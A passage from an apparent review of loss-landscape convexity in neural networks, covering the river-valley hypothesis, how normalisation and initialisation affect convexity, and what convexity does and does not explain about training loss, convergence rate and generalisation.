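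Wen and colleagues propose that the loss of a language model resembles a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping river. With large steps, the weights move along the river while bouncing between the sides, and in the cooldown they sink to the bottom. Belloni and colleagues found similar cross-sections of the loss in a language model and an image network. But Defazio notes that a river valley can itself be convex, so these observations don't distinguish between the two explanations.

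**Normalisation and architecture.** A layer followed by normalisation computes the same function when its weights are multiplied by a positive constant. The loss then depends only on the direction of those weights, and a continuous loss of this kind cannot be convex unless it is constant. Yet normalisation is common in networks that train well. Defazio explains that it makes the effective step size depend on the size of the weights, and therefore on the size of the gradients. Making the step size inversely proportional to the squared gradient length corrects for this. The same correction follows from convex theory for a different reason, so its practical success doesn't show which explanation is right. Initialisation also matters. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, 54% of residual networks trained with SGD and batch normalisation had a rising loss somewhere on the line from initial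 to final weights, compared with none when each block started as the identity function.

### Low loss, speed and generalisation

Convexity is most directly relevant to whether training reaches a low loss. The exact convex programs give the lowest possible loss for some networks, and the mean-field theorems give conditions under which gradient descent reaches it. We have neither for large language models. Defazio's fitted curve for the 500-million-parameter model approaches a loss of 2.072, but this is only where that run appears to be heading, and other weights might achieve a lower loss.

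Hidden convexity alone does not guarantee fast training. If the change of variables is badly behaved, convexity in the new variables guarantees no useful rate for gradient descent on the weights, as Jarre's example showed. The $1/\sqrt T$ rate in the schedule experiments comes from a theorem that assumes the loss is convex in the weights. At this rate, halving the excess loss takes four times as many steps. The experiments are evidence that large-scale training follows this rate after the initial period, but they don't explain why.

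Convexity alone does not explain generalisation, because equally good solutions of a convex training problem can make different predictions on new inputs. Schaipp and colleagues could compare their bound with validation loss because their models saw hardly any example twice, so training and validation loss were nearly equal. When Bu, Xu and Mao's models overfitted severely, the theory still predicted the training loss but not the test loss. Lucas and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a network generalises and whether its loss falls steadily along the straight line.
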